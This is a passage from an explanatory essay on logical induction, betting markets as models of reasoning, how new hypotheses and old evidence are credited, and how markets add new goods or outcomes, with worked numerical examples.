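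### New traders in a fixed language

Unlike conditionalisation, the logical induction algorithm has a step for adding something new. Trader 1,000 has no effect on prices for the first 999 days, then starts to trade. Adding it doesn't require taking credence away from the older traders, though it still has to earn any lasting influence.

A price can also rise from zero. Each day, MarketMaker prices only the sentences that TradingFirm trades in and leaves the rest at 0. This zero is a placeholder, and it changes as soon as a new trader tries to buy. In the long run, the price of a sentence can't approach zero unless the deductive process refutes the sentence. If the price of an unrefuted sentence did approach zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50p, another for at most 25p, and so on, halving the maximum price each time. It would never spend more than £1, but there would be no limit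 to what its shares might be worth. Lindley's recommendation to keep credences away from 0 and 1 therefore follows, in the limit, from the logical induction criterion.

Someone has to choose the language before trading starts. Traders can combine its basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not", but they can't add new ones. The basic sentences needn't be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest they could describe the bits of a webcam image, in which case the market would learn to predict the image.

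Suppose the inspector's language has a basic sentence for each test result and one for the kitchen being negligent, but no way to mention the strips. A new trader might notice that every test comes back positive and buy shares in the next positive result until they cost almost £1. The market would then predict her tests very well. But nobody could bet that the strips were contaminated, even though the trader's program would contain something like a concept of bad strips. The market would therefore have no credence in that explanation, and a goal such as "use clean strips" would have nothing to refer to.

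A richer language reduces this problem. The language of arithmetic can describe any computer program, including one that simulates a kitchen with contaminated strips, so a trader could bet that the test results match that program's output. Solomonoff induction covers new hypotheses in the same way. But someone would still have to recognise that one of the program's variables stood for contamination, which is again the problem of ontology identification. And if the inspector bought a new instrument, the language would have no sentences for its readings unless someone had included them in advance. Some later models let the list of goods grow as well as the list of traders.

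The fixed language also limits how far the market relaxes the assumption of a shared ontology. Ngo wanted one part of an agent to be able to object to another part's plan without translating the objection. In a logical inductor, a trader can bet against the plan for reasons that no other trader can follow, but the bet itself must be on a sentence that both traders share, such as "the plan will succeed".

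The algorithm works through a list that already contains every efficient trader, so it is also a stretch to say that it thinks of new hypotheses. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors invent their theories "by sheer brute force". They think a strong solution would explain how to generate good new theories, such as the one Einstein used to explain a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Logical induction shares this weakness with Solomonoff's theory.

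### Cost, strictness and the order of the list

Unlike Solomonoff induction, the algorithm is computable, but it is far too slow to run. Suppose TradingFirm trades in 30 sentences. To check one set of prices, MarketMaker has to consider about a billion (2³⁰) combinations of true and false. Even if it tried only prices in whole pence, it would have about 10⁶⁰ sets to choose from. The number of sentences also tends to grow as more traders enter. Nobody can direct the computation towards a particular question, such as a conjecture that a mathematician cares about.

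Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. They hope it will be useful as an ideal to which people can compare practical methods, as Solomonoff's theory has been. They suggest that someone could take a narrow subject and very simple traders, find approximate prices by a faster method, and see whether the prices came to follow logical patterns. That seems a sensible test, but its success would be evidence for the faster method, not the original algorithm.

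A more serious objection is that the criterion itself may be too strict. It requires the market to resist all efficient traders, including one that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n, and not just the traders that an agent is likely to meet or those with no more computing power than the agent.

To satisfy the criterion, an agent has to do calculations that are beyond the limits placed on the traders. Suppose instead that an efficient program could calculate all the market's prices. Each day, a trader could use this program to find the exact price of a new sentence which states that its own price that day is below 50p. The trader would buy if the price was below 50p and sell if it wasn't. This order is allowed because the trader sets it in advance, without reacting to the price it sees in the market. The trader would win at least 50p on every share, and by waiting for each bet to settle before placing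 another, it would never risk more than 50p. The market would therefore be exploitable.

The usual response is to weaken the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the method does not depend on polynomials, and that limiting traders to, say, n² steps would produce a cruder market that was quicker to compute. This standard is easier to meet but still too strict for a bounded reasoner, because the market would need more computing power than its traders. A person or program with a fixed amount of computing power per day can at most avoid losing to traders considerably simpler than itself. The criterion is also too lenient, because it concerns only the limit and so does not guarantee good prices on any day when the agent has to act.

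The order in which the algorithm lists the traders is also arbitrary. Moving a trader from tenth place to fortieth delays its entry by 30 days and divides its starting weight by about a billion. The theorems hold for any order, because every trader enters eventually. But at any time, two logical inductors that list the traders in different orders may have very different prices, much as two versions of Solomonoff induction may disagree because they use different programming languages.

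These differences disappear for sentences that the deductive process eventually proves or refutes. But arithmetic contains sentences that its axioms neither prove nor refute. The criterion doesn't determine the final prices of those sentences, so two inductors could disagree about them forever. If an agent used such prices to make decisions, the order of the list would influence its actions, almost as a preference would.

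## New hypotheses as new traders

In a market of Kelly bettors, a new hypothesis can enter as a new bettor. Suppose the inspector's colleagues have £99 between them and all give each dish a 40 per cent chance of testing positive. Nora then joins with £1. She suspects most of the strips are contaminated, so she gives each dish an 80 per cent chance.

Each positive result multiplies a bettor's money by their credence divided by the price. Everyone pays the same price, so Nora's money doubles relative to her colleagues' (0.8 / 0.4 = 2).

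| Positive results since Nora joined | Nora's money : her colleagues' | Nora's share | Price of the next positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 40.4p |
| 3 | 8 : 99 | 7% | 43.0p |
| 6 | 64 : 99 | 39% | 55.7p |
| 7 | 128 : 99 | 56% | 62.6p |
| 10 | 1,024 : 99 | 91% | 76.5p |

She has more than half the money after seven positive results. Her arrival doesn't change the ratios between her colleagues' shares, so the market follows reverse Bayesianism when she joins. Her starting stake is as arbitrary as the credence of a new hypothesis under that rule, but a small stake only delays her. She would have needed 10 positive results if she had joined with a thousandth of the money, and 20 if she had joined with a millionth.

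The table assumes that every test is positive. If Nora's 80 per cent is exactly right, one test in five will be negative on average, and each negative result cuts her relative wealth to a third (0.2 / 0.6). She would typically need about 14 tests to hold more than half the total wealth.

### The problem of old evidence

Now suppose the inspector had already run ten tests, all positive, before Nora thought of contamination. Her hypothesis explains those results better than her colleagues' does, but she didn't predict them, and it isn't obvious whether the market should pay her for them.

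The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a version of this problem for Bayesians in 1980. Once an agent is certain of some evidence E, c(E) = 1, so for any hypothesis H,

c(H | E) = c(H and E) / c(E) = c(H).

Conditionalising on E therefore changes nothing. Yet scientists often count old evidence in favour of a new theory. By 1915, astronomers had known for over 50 years that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. Einstein showed that year that general relativity accounted for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory.

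Glymour thought the argument from old evidence, if sound, was "destructive of the whole theory of subjective probability". *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) quotes this verdict and rejects it, holding that the theory treats old evidence correctly. That is reasonable for a hypothesis the agent was already considering when the evidence arrived, because the evidence has already changed the agent's credence in it, but it doesn't help with a hypothesis the agent wasn't yet considering.

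Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that a scientist's credence in a theory rises when the scientist learns that the theory implies the evidence. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit, but he had to work out what his equations implied about it. This reply requires an agent that can be uncertain about logic, as a logical inductor is. Philosophers still disagreed about the reply decades later. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), a blog post, lists a new solution in Garber's style from 2015 and a 2017 paper by Howson called "Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not". The reply doesn't determine what the market should pay Nora, since everyone can see at once that contaminated strips would explain the results.

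### Theories fitted to the record

If the market paid Nora in full for the ten earlier results, her money would double ten times relative to her colleagues'. She would have 91 per cent of the total as soon as she joined.

But Felix, who knows nothing about kitchens or strips, could look at the same results and claim that these ten dishes were bound to test positive and the next is bound to test negative. His theory gives each past result a probability of 1, so full payment would multiply his money by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, relative to the colleagues'. The table shows what each of them would hold after joining alone with £1.

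| Payment for the ten past results | Nora's share | Felix's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Half (as if there had been five) | 24% | 50% |
| Full | 91% | 99% |

Paying for only part of the record doesn't solve the problem, because Felix does better than Nora at any rate of payment above zero. He would lose everything if the eleventh dish tested positive, but someone else could then arrive with a theory fitted to all eleven results.

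*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that limiting the total prior of such theories, as a catch-all with a definite prior does, isn't enough to contain them. Suppose someone is tossing a fair coin, and an agent gives "the coin is fair" a prior of 1/2 and keeps the other 1/2 in reserve for new hypotheses. The first new hypothesis gets half the reserve, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the reserve never runs out. Each new hypothesis fits every toss so far, makes a strongly biased prediction about the next one, and gives heads and tails equal probability after that.

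If newcomer number i arrives i + 3 tosses after the previous one, the rival hypotheses lose so much likelihood in the meantime that the newcomer starts with most of the agent's credence, despite its tiny prior. The agent's predictions therefore go wrong each time a newcomer arrives, even though the true hypothesis is already among its hypotheses. If the newcomers stopped arriving, the agent would converge on the truth. Late hypotheses keep getting too much probability in this example, whereas Earman had worried that late theories would start with too little to compete.

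### How much credit old evidence deserves

Solomonoff induction gives a late hypothesis full credit for earlier data, as if it had been on the list from the start. Its prior protects the agent from theories fitted to the record. A program that lists ten tosses of a fair coin gains a factor of 1,024 in likelihood, but storing the list takes about ten extra bits, which divides its prior by about 1,024. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of astronomers who kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles, smaller circles on which the planets were supposed to move. Each epicycle improved the fit but made the theory more complex.

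Logical induction gives a new trader no credit for how it would have done before it entered. The trader can use the record to decide what to buy, but it can profit only from trades it makes after entering. Changing this would be difficult because the newcomer's earlier trades would have changed the prices, and other traders' orders depend on those prices. Ngo points out that one would apparently have to run the whole market again. Nora's earnings from the earlier tests are easy to calculate because a Kelly bettor divides her money in the same way whatever the prices are.

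According to Ngo, scientists take a middle course, counting old evidence but giving much more weight to successful predictions. They can't rely on a complexity penalty because nobody can measure a real theory's complexity precisely. Scientists can also hide much of that complexity in the extra assumptions they use to get predictions from the theory. A commenter compares this to having only a very noisy ruler. If the inspector underestimated the length of Felix's theory by five bits, she would set its prior 32 times too high. A prediction is a safer test because Felix can't adjust his theory to fit a result he hasn't seen.

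Philosophers have argued about this since the nineteenth century, when William Whewell stressed the importance of novel predictions and John Stuart Mill thought their advantage was merely psychological. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, examine the question with a hypothetical murder case closely based on a real one. Police see a man running from a park where someone has just stabbed a drug dealer. He says he only witnessed the murder, and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". About 1 per cent of the city's population are Pacific Islanders. A DNA consultant reports that blood from an unknown person at the scene has a profile that is very rare in most populations but much more common among Samoans.

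The strength of the man's story as evidence depends on whether he knew about the DNA report when he told it. Mortera and Thompson assume that a truthful witness who had seen a Samoan killer would say so either way. They estimate that a guilty man would have a 5 per cent chance of inventing a Samoan killer if he didn't know about the report, but would be certain to if he did. Given the DNA report, his story therefore favours a Samoan killer over his own guilt by 20 to 1 if he didn't know about it, and not at all if he did.

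The probabilities are Mortera and Thompson's own judgements, but the reasoning also applies to Nora. If she had read that the manufacturer was recalling the strips and formed her view before seeing any results, the ten positives should count in full, however late she joined. If she got the idea from the results, they should count for less, because she might have found an explanation whatever they were. The market records only when she joined, not whether she could have fitted her theory to the results.

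Ngo suggests that traders might allow for this themselves if they had enough information about one another. A bookmaker taking bets on yesterday's race would expect most bettors to know the winner, and would therefore offer much worse odds. Nobody has worked out how traders would learn which of their competitors had already seen the results.

### Forecasters who abstain or join late

Without such information, a market can start each newcomer's account on the day they join. Researchers in online learning have proved how well this works. They study a learner that combines the predictions of several "experts", which can be any forecasting rules. The learner's regret relative to an expert is its total loss minus that expert's. If loss is surprise measured in bits, the learner can combine predictions as a Kelly market does, with the price as its prediction and each expert's share of the money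 as that expert's weight. The proven limits on regret hold for any sequence of outcomes, without assuming that any expert is right.

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues allow experts to abstain, and call such experts specialists. For example, when sorting news articles into categories such as politics and weather, there might be a specialist for each of 100,000 words, which predicts only when its word appears in the article. Their algorithm combines the predictions of the specialists that are "awake", meaning those that don't abstain. It then updates only the weights of those specialists, keeping their total weight the same.

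Suppose all 100,000 specialists start with equal weight. Then, over the articles that contain a given word, the learner's total surprise can exceed that of the word's specialist by at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, however many articles there are. Unlike a Bayesian hypothesis, which has to give every observation a probability, a specialist can abstain. Most scientific theories are specialists too. As the same commenter points out, the law of conservation of energy doesn't give the half-life of tritium.

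*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) treats a newcomer as a specialist that was asleep until it joined. Its GrowingHedge algorithm sets the newcomer's past loss equal to the learner's own, as if the newcomer had always agreed with the market. A bettor who agrees with the market price neither gains nor loses, so the newcomer gets no credit or blame for the past. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* uses the same remedy against theories fitted to old data.

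Suppose an expert joins on day τ, along with enough others to make m newcomers that day. With one choice of starting weights, the learner's extra surprise from day τ to day T, compared with that expert's, is at most

log m + log τ + log(1 + log T),

where the logarithms are natural and dividing the result by 0.69 converts it to bits. If one expert joins each day, the learner's extra surprise compared with the expert who joins on day 11 is at most 6.4 bits by day 1,000 and 7.3 bits by day one million.

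To see where this limit comes from, suppose the expert who joins on day τ gets 1/τ of a share in the market's total wealth. The newcomer on day 11 then gets 1/11 of a share. By that day there are 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11 = 3.02 shares in all, so the newcomer starts with 3 per cent of the wealth. By day 1,000 there are at most 1 + log 1,000 = 7.9 shares. If the newcomer had predicted as well as the market, it would have at least 1/11 of a share out of 7.9, or about 1.15 per cent. Each bit by which its total surprise is lower than the market's doubles that percentage. Nobody can hold more than 100 per cent, so the newcomer's total surprise can be at most log₂(11 × 7.9) = 6.4 bits lower than the market's.

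The limit doesn't depend on how many experts join after day 11, so adding many theories like Felix's can't do unlimited damage. However, these weights favour experts who join early. For an expert who joins on day 900, the limit on day 1,000 is 12.8 bits. If every expert got one whole share, the limit would be about 10 bits for all of them, but it would grow with the number of experts.

Mourtada and Maillard also compare the learner with someone who follows one expert and then switches to a better one that has just arrived, much as physicists switched from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. If one new expert arrives each day and the only switch is on day 501, the learner's total surprise by day 1,000 exceeds that person's by at most about 19 bits. Another of their algorithms can also return to older experts. On day t it takes a fraction 1/t of every expert's weight and redistributes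 it among the experts, so one that has done badly keeps enough weight to recover.

These results start from the moment an expert joins. They don't explain where the new expert came from.

### Traders that create other traders

Ngo considers logical induction a major step towards a formal theory of how science works. Most possible traders, like most possible theories, aren't yet under consideration, and those that are don't have to make predictions about everything. But the algorithm adds traders from a fixed list, whereas scientists usually get new theories by improving old ones. In 2026 Ngo proposed three changes.

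Under the first, existing traders would influence which traders enter each day. This could explain why people look for new concepts near the ones that already work. If traders who had done well betting on contaminated strips could nominate newcomers, a trader who distinguished between batches of strips might enter the market well before its turn on the list.

Ngo doesn't specify how traders would nominate newcomers or what they would gain by doing so. Successful traders might do best by keeping rivals out, but the proof that no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor depends on every efficient trader entering eventually. One safeguard would be to take every second newcomer from the original list, which would delay the traders on it but not exclude any.

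The second change would let traders give money to revised versions of themselves. Suppose Omar, one of the inspector's colleagues, holds £60 of the market's £100 when he learns about the strips. He gives £15 to a new version of himself that puts the chance of a positive result at 80 per cent, while everyone else stays at 40 per cent. The new version holds more than half the money after three positive results (a ratio of 120 to 85), whereas Nora needs seven.

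Inheritance would help explain how a concept survives a change of theory. Chemists who learned that water was a compound didn't have to establish again that it quenches thirst and dissolves salt. Inheritance would also let old evidence support a new theory without rewarding theories fitted to the record, because Omar can back Felix's theory if he thinks it deserves support, but only with money he has already won.

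Part of the mathematics of such gifts already exists. Mourtada and Maillard use a general bound which implies that if a forecaster gives a quarter of its weight to a successor, and switching to the successor that day would have been best, the switch adds at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits to the learner's loss. But this calculation takes the size of the gift as given. Nobody has formalised how a trader should decide which revisions to support, or how much of the old version's success came from the parts that the new version keeps.

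Ngo's third change would let traders invest in one another, so that a trader could represent a higher-level concept by combining others. For example, a trader might back Nora when the inspector's strips come from an old box and Omar when they come from a new box. Its own program would need only a rule about boxes, and it could rely on Nora's and Omar's programs without copying them. Similarly, people use the concept "infection" without keeping a full theory of bacteria and viruses in mind. But an investment in a trader is worth whatever that trader will earn, which may depend on its investments in others, including the original investor. A formal version would have to define these values without circularity and limit losses that could spread from one trader to the next.

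Ngo is unsure which of the three changes are important and which only add details that the original theory was right to leave out.

### Wealth and truth

Ngo objects to treating a trader's wealth as a measure of how true its theory is, mainly because traders have to compete for wealth, while any number of theories can be true or nearly true. Suppose Nora has £64 and divides it among 64 versions of her theory that give very slightly different probabilities. Each version has only £1 but is about as accurate as the original. Traders also have to disagree with the market price to gain wealth. Once the price of a positive share reaches 80p, a newcomer who gives 80 per cent will never gain anything, even if that figure is exactly right. A trader who bets against the consensus could become richer than one who agrees with it, even if the consensus is more accurate overall.

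A Bayesian agent also has to divide its credence among 64 versions of a hypothesis. But those versions exclude one another, so their credences add up to the probability that one of them is true. The combined wealth of several traders has no similar meaning, because the traders may be right about different subjects, or one may profit from inconsistent prices without predicting what is true.

Grouping similar traders would deal with Nora's 64 versions, but someone would have to decide which traders count as similar. Ngo suggests asking what we want a measure of truth for. One answer is that it should determine how far we let a theory, rather than habit, guide our actions. A doctor with a poor theory of a disease may do better to use remedies that have worked before, while a very good theory can justify a treatment that seems strange.

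Another commenter on Ngo's proposals objects that wealth means even less in logical induction than this suggests, because the amount each trader can bet depends heavily on its place in an arbitrary list. The algorithm also never permanently excludes a trader for losing money, since copies with larger budgets keep trading, and it must run the trader's program every day. The commenter prefers the boundedly rational inductive agent, a model in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The agent doesn't run hypotheses that have run out of money, so wealth determines which ones get computing time.

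## New concepts as new goods

When Nora joined the inspector's market, she brought a new opinion about a good the market already sold. Her bets moved the price of "the next dish tests positive", but she couldn't bet on "the strips are contaminated" because nobody had listed it. If someone lists it, every trader can bet for or against it, including those who think Nora is wrong, and the market gains a credence about contamination.

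Adding a good changes the market's ontology because it lets traders have opinions about a question that couldn't be expressed in the market before. A new trader only adds an opinion on existing questions, so the ontology stays the same.

Nora's concept was arguably already part of the market's implicit ontology, because it affected the prices. But the other traders couldn't bet against it or combine it with their own ideas, and it would have stopped mattering if Nora had lost her money, whereas a good can remain in the market after the trader who first wanted it is gone.

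A new good adds a concept to the ontology when the existing goods don't determine what it is worth. If a cinema market sells "thriller" and "comedy", adding "thriller or comedy" doesn't add a concept, because it only names something traders could already buy.

### A market whose list of goods grows

Abram Demski has sketched a market in which the list of goods gets longer every day. The goods can be anything, an idea he takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and they don't have to be propositions that someone will eventually prove or refute. Demski wrote the model quickly and warns that some of the mathematics may need repair. It works as follows:

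1. Every good has a price between 0 and $1. The dollar is the first good on the list, and its price is always $1.
2. On day n, the list contains n goods.
3. A new trader arrives each day. The one who arrives on day n has 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars and may also bring quantities of other goods.
4. Each day the market-maker sets all the prices, and the traders then decide how much to buy or sell.
5. A trader can sell a good short, which means selling a share they don't own and owing it. They must keep $1 in hand for every share they owe, in case its price rises that far.
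6. A trader's net worth is the value of everything they hold at today's prices, minus what they owe. Trading doesn't change it that day, but later price changes do. Traders get richer by buying what is about to rise and selling what is about to fall.

Demski limits the money in the whole economy to $1, and one reader wondered how that could fit with a number of traders that grows forever. The endowments fit because they are $1/4, $1/8, $1/16 and so on, which add up to 50 cents even with infinitely many traders. But that total counts only dollars, and if every newcomer also brought one share of something and each share later rose to $1, total wealth would have no limit. Demski doesn't say how many shares newcomers may bring. Allowing the trader who arrives on day n at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ shares would keep the total within $1.

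The traders have slightly more freedom than in logical induction, where the continuity requirement excludes rules such as "buy below 3 cents and sell above 3 cents". Demski allows this rule as long as the trader accepts any order between the buy order and the sell order at exactly 3 cents. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's, then guarantees that suitable prices exist.

The market-maker can predict the current day's orders perfectly, though not the next day's, and it chooses prices that leave it with no risk. In Demski's example, Alice has 70 cents to spend on a good G, and Bob has 30 cents to back short sales of G. At a price of m dollars, Alice can buy 0.70/m shares. Bob receives m dollars for each share he sells but must hold $1 against it, so each share ties up 1 − m dollars of his own money, and he can sell 0.30/(1 − m) shares. The two amounts match when m = 0.70.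 Alice then buys one share for 70 cents, and Bob has $1 and owes one share.

| Later price of G | Alice's share | Bob's $1 minus the share he owes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | $1.00 |
| 70 cents | 70 cents | 30 cents | $1.00 |
| $1 | $1.00 | 0 | $1.00 |

Whatever happens to the price, Bob's gain is Alice's loss, and the market-maker owes nothing. The price is Alice's fraction of the money the two have committed. The example doesn't specify what G is, and G never has to turn out to be true or false.

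### Contracts between goods

The designers of the logical inductor built classical logic into it by putting every combination of its sentences with "and", "or" and "not" on sale, so Demski thinks its success is no argument for classical logic. He reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every claim is either true or false. In that version, the prices of a claim and its negation needn't add up to 1. Demski himself starts with a market that has no logic built in and looks for a logic in the trades that people can always make safely.

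Suppose you have a certificate that pays $1 if tomorrow is rainy and starts cloudy, and a friend has one that pays $1 if tomorrow is rainy. You should be willing to swap, whatever the prices, because "rainy and starts cloudy" implies "rainy", so your friend's certificate pays whenever yours does. In general, if you can't lose by swapping one certificate for another, the condition on the first implies the condition on the second.

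Demski then lets the market-maker sell contracts whose payoffs depend on the prices of goods. A contract might pay $1 if G costs at least 7 cents on day 4. Like goods, contracts must always be worth between $0 and $1. A few simple contracts behave like logical operators, although "and" and "or" each come in two kinds.

| Contract | What it pays | Value if G is 60 cents and H is 70 cents | Value if G is 60 cents and H is "not G" |
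|---|---|---|---|
| Not G | $1 minus the price of G | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| G or H, first kind | whichever is worth more | 70 cents | 60 cents |
| G or H, second kind | the sum of the two prices, up to $1 | $1 | $1 |
| G and H, first kind | whichever is worth less | 60 cents | 40 cents |
| G and H, second kind | the sum of the two prices minus $1, or nothing if that is negative | 30 cents | 0 |

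"Not G" is the same as selling G short and setting aside the $1. These are the operations of a logic with degrees of truth that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed in the 1920s. Demski believes they can approximate any contract of the type he considers, but he hasn't found a proof.

The prices of G and "not G" always add up to $1, but neither has to end at $0 or $1. In classical logic, "G or not G" is always true. Here, under the first kind of "or", it is worth at least 50 cents, and it is worth $1 only when G is worth $0 or $1.

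Demski reads this as a logic of vague concepts. Suppose G is "this soup is hot". If the soup is lukewarm, 60 cents may be the right price for G forever, with no hidden fact left to discover. Someone who thinks every meaningful claim is true or false would instead expect the price to settle at $1 or $0 once enough people had tasted the soup.

But a price of 60 cents can also reflect ignorance about a clear question. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it, so "heads" and "tails" each cost 50 cents. The first kind of contract for "heads and tails" lets its holder collect something worth 50 cents today, although the coin can't show both. The second kind correctly values this combination at 0, but it also gives 0 for "both heads" with two separate coins, which has a probability of 25 per cent. No fixed rule can give the probability of "G and H" from the two prices alone, because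 that probability also depends on how G and H are related. Demski says he would like to know when such a market comes to treat its goods in the classical way. Until someone shows this, the logic doesn't separate vagueness from uncertainty.

It may also miss part of what vagueness is. A commenter on *Informality*, Demski's follow-up essay, argues that the meanings of vague sentences shift with context and can become precise, so degrees of truth don't fully describe them. For instance, "hot" soup for a toddler is cooler than "hot" soup for a chef. If the toddler's parent would price G at $1 and the chef at 20 cents, a price of 60 cents doesn't show that each has a definite answer.

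### Evidence as a rich trader's purchases

Ordinary betting markets have a judge who announces the result and makes the losers pay. Demski replaces this judge with a trader who has unlimited money and whose offers lead to the same payouts. To settle G as true, the rich trader offers $1 for every share. Alice can then sell her share for $1, and Bob has to pay $1 to buy back the share he owes. To settle G as false, the rich trader offers to sell shares at any price above zero, which makes Alice's share worthless and leaves Bob with the whole dollar.

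Evidence is then also a kind of prediction. When Alice buys G at 70 cents, she is predicting that its price will rise. If Carol later buys it at 80 cents, her purchase is evidence that Alice was right, but it is also Carol's own prediction, and later purchases may count against it. Demski calls anything with this double role a judgement. Learning a fact for certain is the special case in which the last buyer never sells.

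Some evidence is stronger than a guess but weaker than a proof. Demski imagines traders who buy sentences for their simplicity, as a scientist might lean towards a simple theory. We have some reason to trust the direction in which these traders push prices, but they can still lose money. He sees philosophical intuitions the same way. People use them to test a theory, but sometimes give them up when the theory is otherwise good enough.

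Unlimited money is dangerous for a trader who changes their mind. If the rich trader bought every share of G at $1 on Monday, sold shares for almost nothing on Tuesday and bought them back at $1 on Wednesday, anyone could get rich by trading with them. Two traders with unlimited money cause the same problem if they disagree. Demski thinks unlimited money is safe for a trader who enforces a fixed minimum, such as keeping the price of G at 5 cents or more, unless another trader with unlimited money insists that G is worth nothing.

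Nothing inside the market distinguishes a judge who knows the truth from one who just has a lot of money, so the market's designer has to decide whom to trust with the money. This is fairly easy for a program that learns from a camera, because the designer can give unlimited funds to a trader who buys whatever the camera shows.

Many concepts have no such buyer. Suppose someone lists "the kitchen is well run". No test strip will settle it, so a trader can profit only from what other traders later pay. The price could stay at 60 cents just because everyone expects it to, or rise to 90 cents because everyone expects a rise. Keynes made a similar complaint about the stock market in 1936, comparing it to a newspaper competition in which readers try to guess which faces the other readers will find prettiest.

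Such a concept can still be tied to the facts if traders connect it to goods that get settled. One trader might buy "the kitchen is well run" after every negative test, and another might buy "the next test is negative" whenever "well run" is expensive. If the price of "well run" were unrelated to food safety, the second trader would lose money and stop, but the concept would stay on the list at whatever price traders chose. Demski's model allows these connections but doesn't guarantee that any will form.

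### Settling a question from submitted evidence

A market can also do without a judge of the outcome by letting traders supply evidence and settling by a count of it. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, design such a market for questions like which of two language models is better at a task. Traders buy shares in the models and can submit test questions. The market closes when it has K questions. Each model's score is the fraction it answers correctly, and a lottery weighted by the scores decides which model's shares pay.

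If the higher-scoring model always won, a trader could change the result by withholding a few questions that their favourite gets wrong. The lottery limits the trader's influence by giving each model a chance of winning proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is a number called the temperature. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds E of the K questions can change the chances by at most E/(τK), summed over all the models. With two models, each one's chance moves by at most half of that. The table assumes that one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the other 50, and that the trader holds 10 questions.

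| Temperature | Chance that the better model wins | Most the trader can change it by withholding questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | no useful limit |
| 0.2 | 73% | 25 percentage points |
| 1 | 55% | 5 percentage points |

A high temperature makes the market hard to manipulate, but the price then depends only weakly on which model is better. At a temperature of 1, a share in the better model would be worth only 55 cents even to someone who knew both scores. Hossain and colleagues reply that the people running the market can ignore the lottery and use the collected questions, which honest traders have no reason to hold back. This is a reasonable defence if you want the questions, but it means no longer using the price to judge which model is better.

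Hossain and colleagues still need an outside judge to reject test questions that are irrelevant, wrong or duplicates. They use a language model, and traders can challenge its decisions by putting up money. The market also has a fixed list of alternatives. It settles a question that no natural event would settle, but only because its designers decided in advance that "better" means answering more of the accepted questions. In Demski's market, a good such as "better" would have no official definition, and its price would depend on how traders used it.

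Hossain and colleagues also describe an earlier design, by Siddarth Srinivasan and others, that is closer to Demski's. It stops at random and pays earlier forecasters for how well they predicted the last forecast, so no one ever announces a result.

### Listing rules for new outcomes

When operators of real prediction markets list a new outcome, how they treat existing bets depends on whether the change is an expansion or a refinement.

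For an expansion, consider a market run by the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised and which Hossain and colleagues build on. If the market-maker has sold sᵢ shares in outcome i, the price of that outcome in dollars is

exp(sᵢ/b) / [exp(s₁/b) + … + exp(sₙ/b)],

where b is a number that the market-maker chooses. The larger b is, the more shares people have to buy to move the price. The prices always add up to $1.

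Suppose b is 100 and the filmgoer's market sells "thriller" and "comedy". Traders have bought about 41 shares in thriller and none in comedy, so the prices are 60 and 40 cents. The market-maker then adds "drama".

| Outcome | Shares sold | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 41 | 60 cents | 42.9 cents |
| Comedy | 0 | 40 cents | 28.6 cents |
| Drama | 0 | not listed | 28.6 cents |

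Thriller still costs one and a half times as much as comedy, because the ratio of their prices is exp((s₁ − s₂)/b), which doesn't involve drama. The formula therefore satisfies reverse Bayesianism automatically. It also sets drama's first price at 28.6 cents, the same as comedy's, but only because nobody has bought a share in either, so that price doesn't reflect anyone's opinion.

A trader who held one share of each old outcome thought the pair was worth exactly $1. The terms of the shares haven't changed, but the pair is now worth 71.4 cents because the old list of outcomes left out a possibility in which neither share pays.

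The market-maker bears some of the cost too. With n outcomes, the most it can lose is b ln n, so adding an outcome raises the limit to b ln(n + 1), in this case from $69 to $110. The limit is $110 if the market-maker lists drama before anyone trades, but $103 if it adds drama at the prices above. Each further outcome raises the limit by less, but the limit grows without bound. If the market-maker added one outcome a day, it could lose up to $691 by day 1,000. Demski's market-maker avoids this risk, but it needs willing traders on both sides.

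As an example of refinement, suppose an election market has a 20-cent contract called "Other" that covers all unlisted candidates. When someone new enters the race, the market splits Other into a contract for that candidate at 5 cents and a narrower Other at 15 cents. The table shows two ways to treat a person who owns 100 shares of the old Other.

| Rule | Value before | Value after | Payment if the new candidate wins |
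|---|---|---|---|
| Give the owner 100 shares in each part | $20 | $5 + $15 = $20 | $100 |
| Leave the owner with the smaller Other | $20 | $15 | nothing |

The first rule preserves the value of the owner's holdings as long as the new prices add up to the old one, so nobody has to agree on the 5-cent and 15-cent prices beforehand. Shares against Other need a rule too. They cost 80 cents and paid out if one of the previously named candidates won. If the market turned them into shares against the smaller Other, they would be worth 85 cents, and their owners would gain 5 cents for nothing. Exchanging each of them for one share in every previously named candidate keeps the value at 80 cents.

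The Iowa Electronic Markets, the University of Iowa's small real-money exchange, has used the first rule for decades. Its *2012 Iowa Republican Caucus Market* (2011) reserved the organisers' right to divide a contract into several new ones, and promised owners of the old contract the same number of each new one. The payments on the new contracts had to add up to the payment on the old one. For the 1996 presidential election, the exchange had already planned to replace its contract for unnamed Republicans with one for a named candidate and one for the rest. Because the value of the "rest" contract may change, the exchange cancels all standing orders for it before the division.

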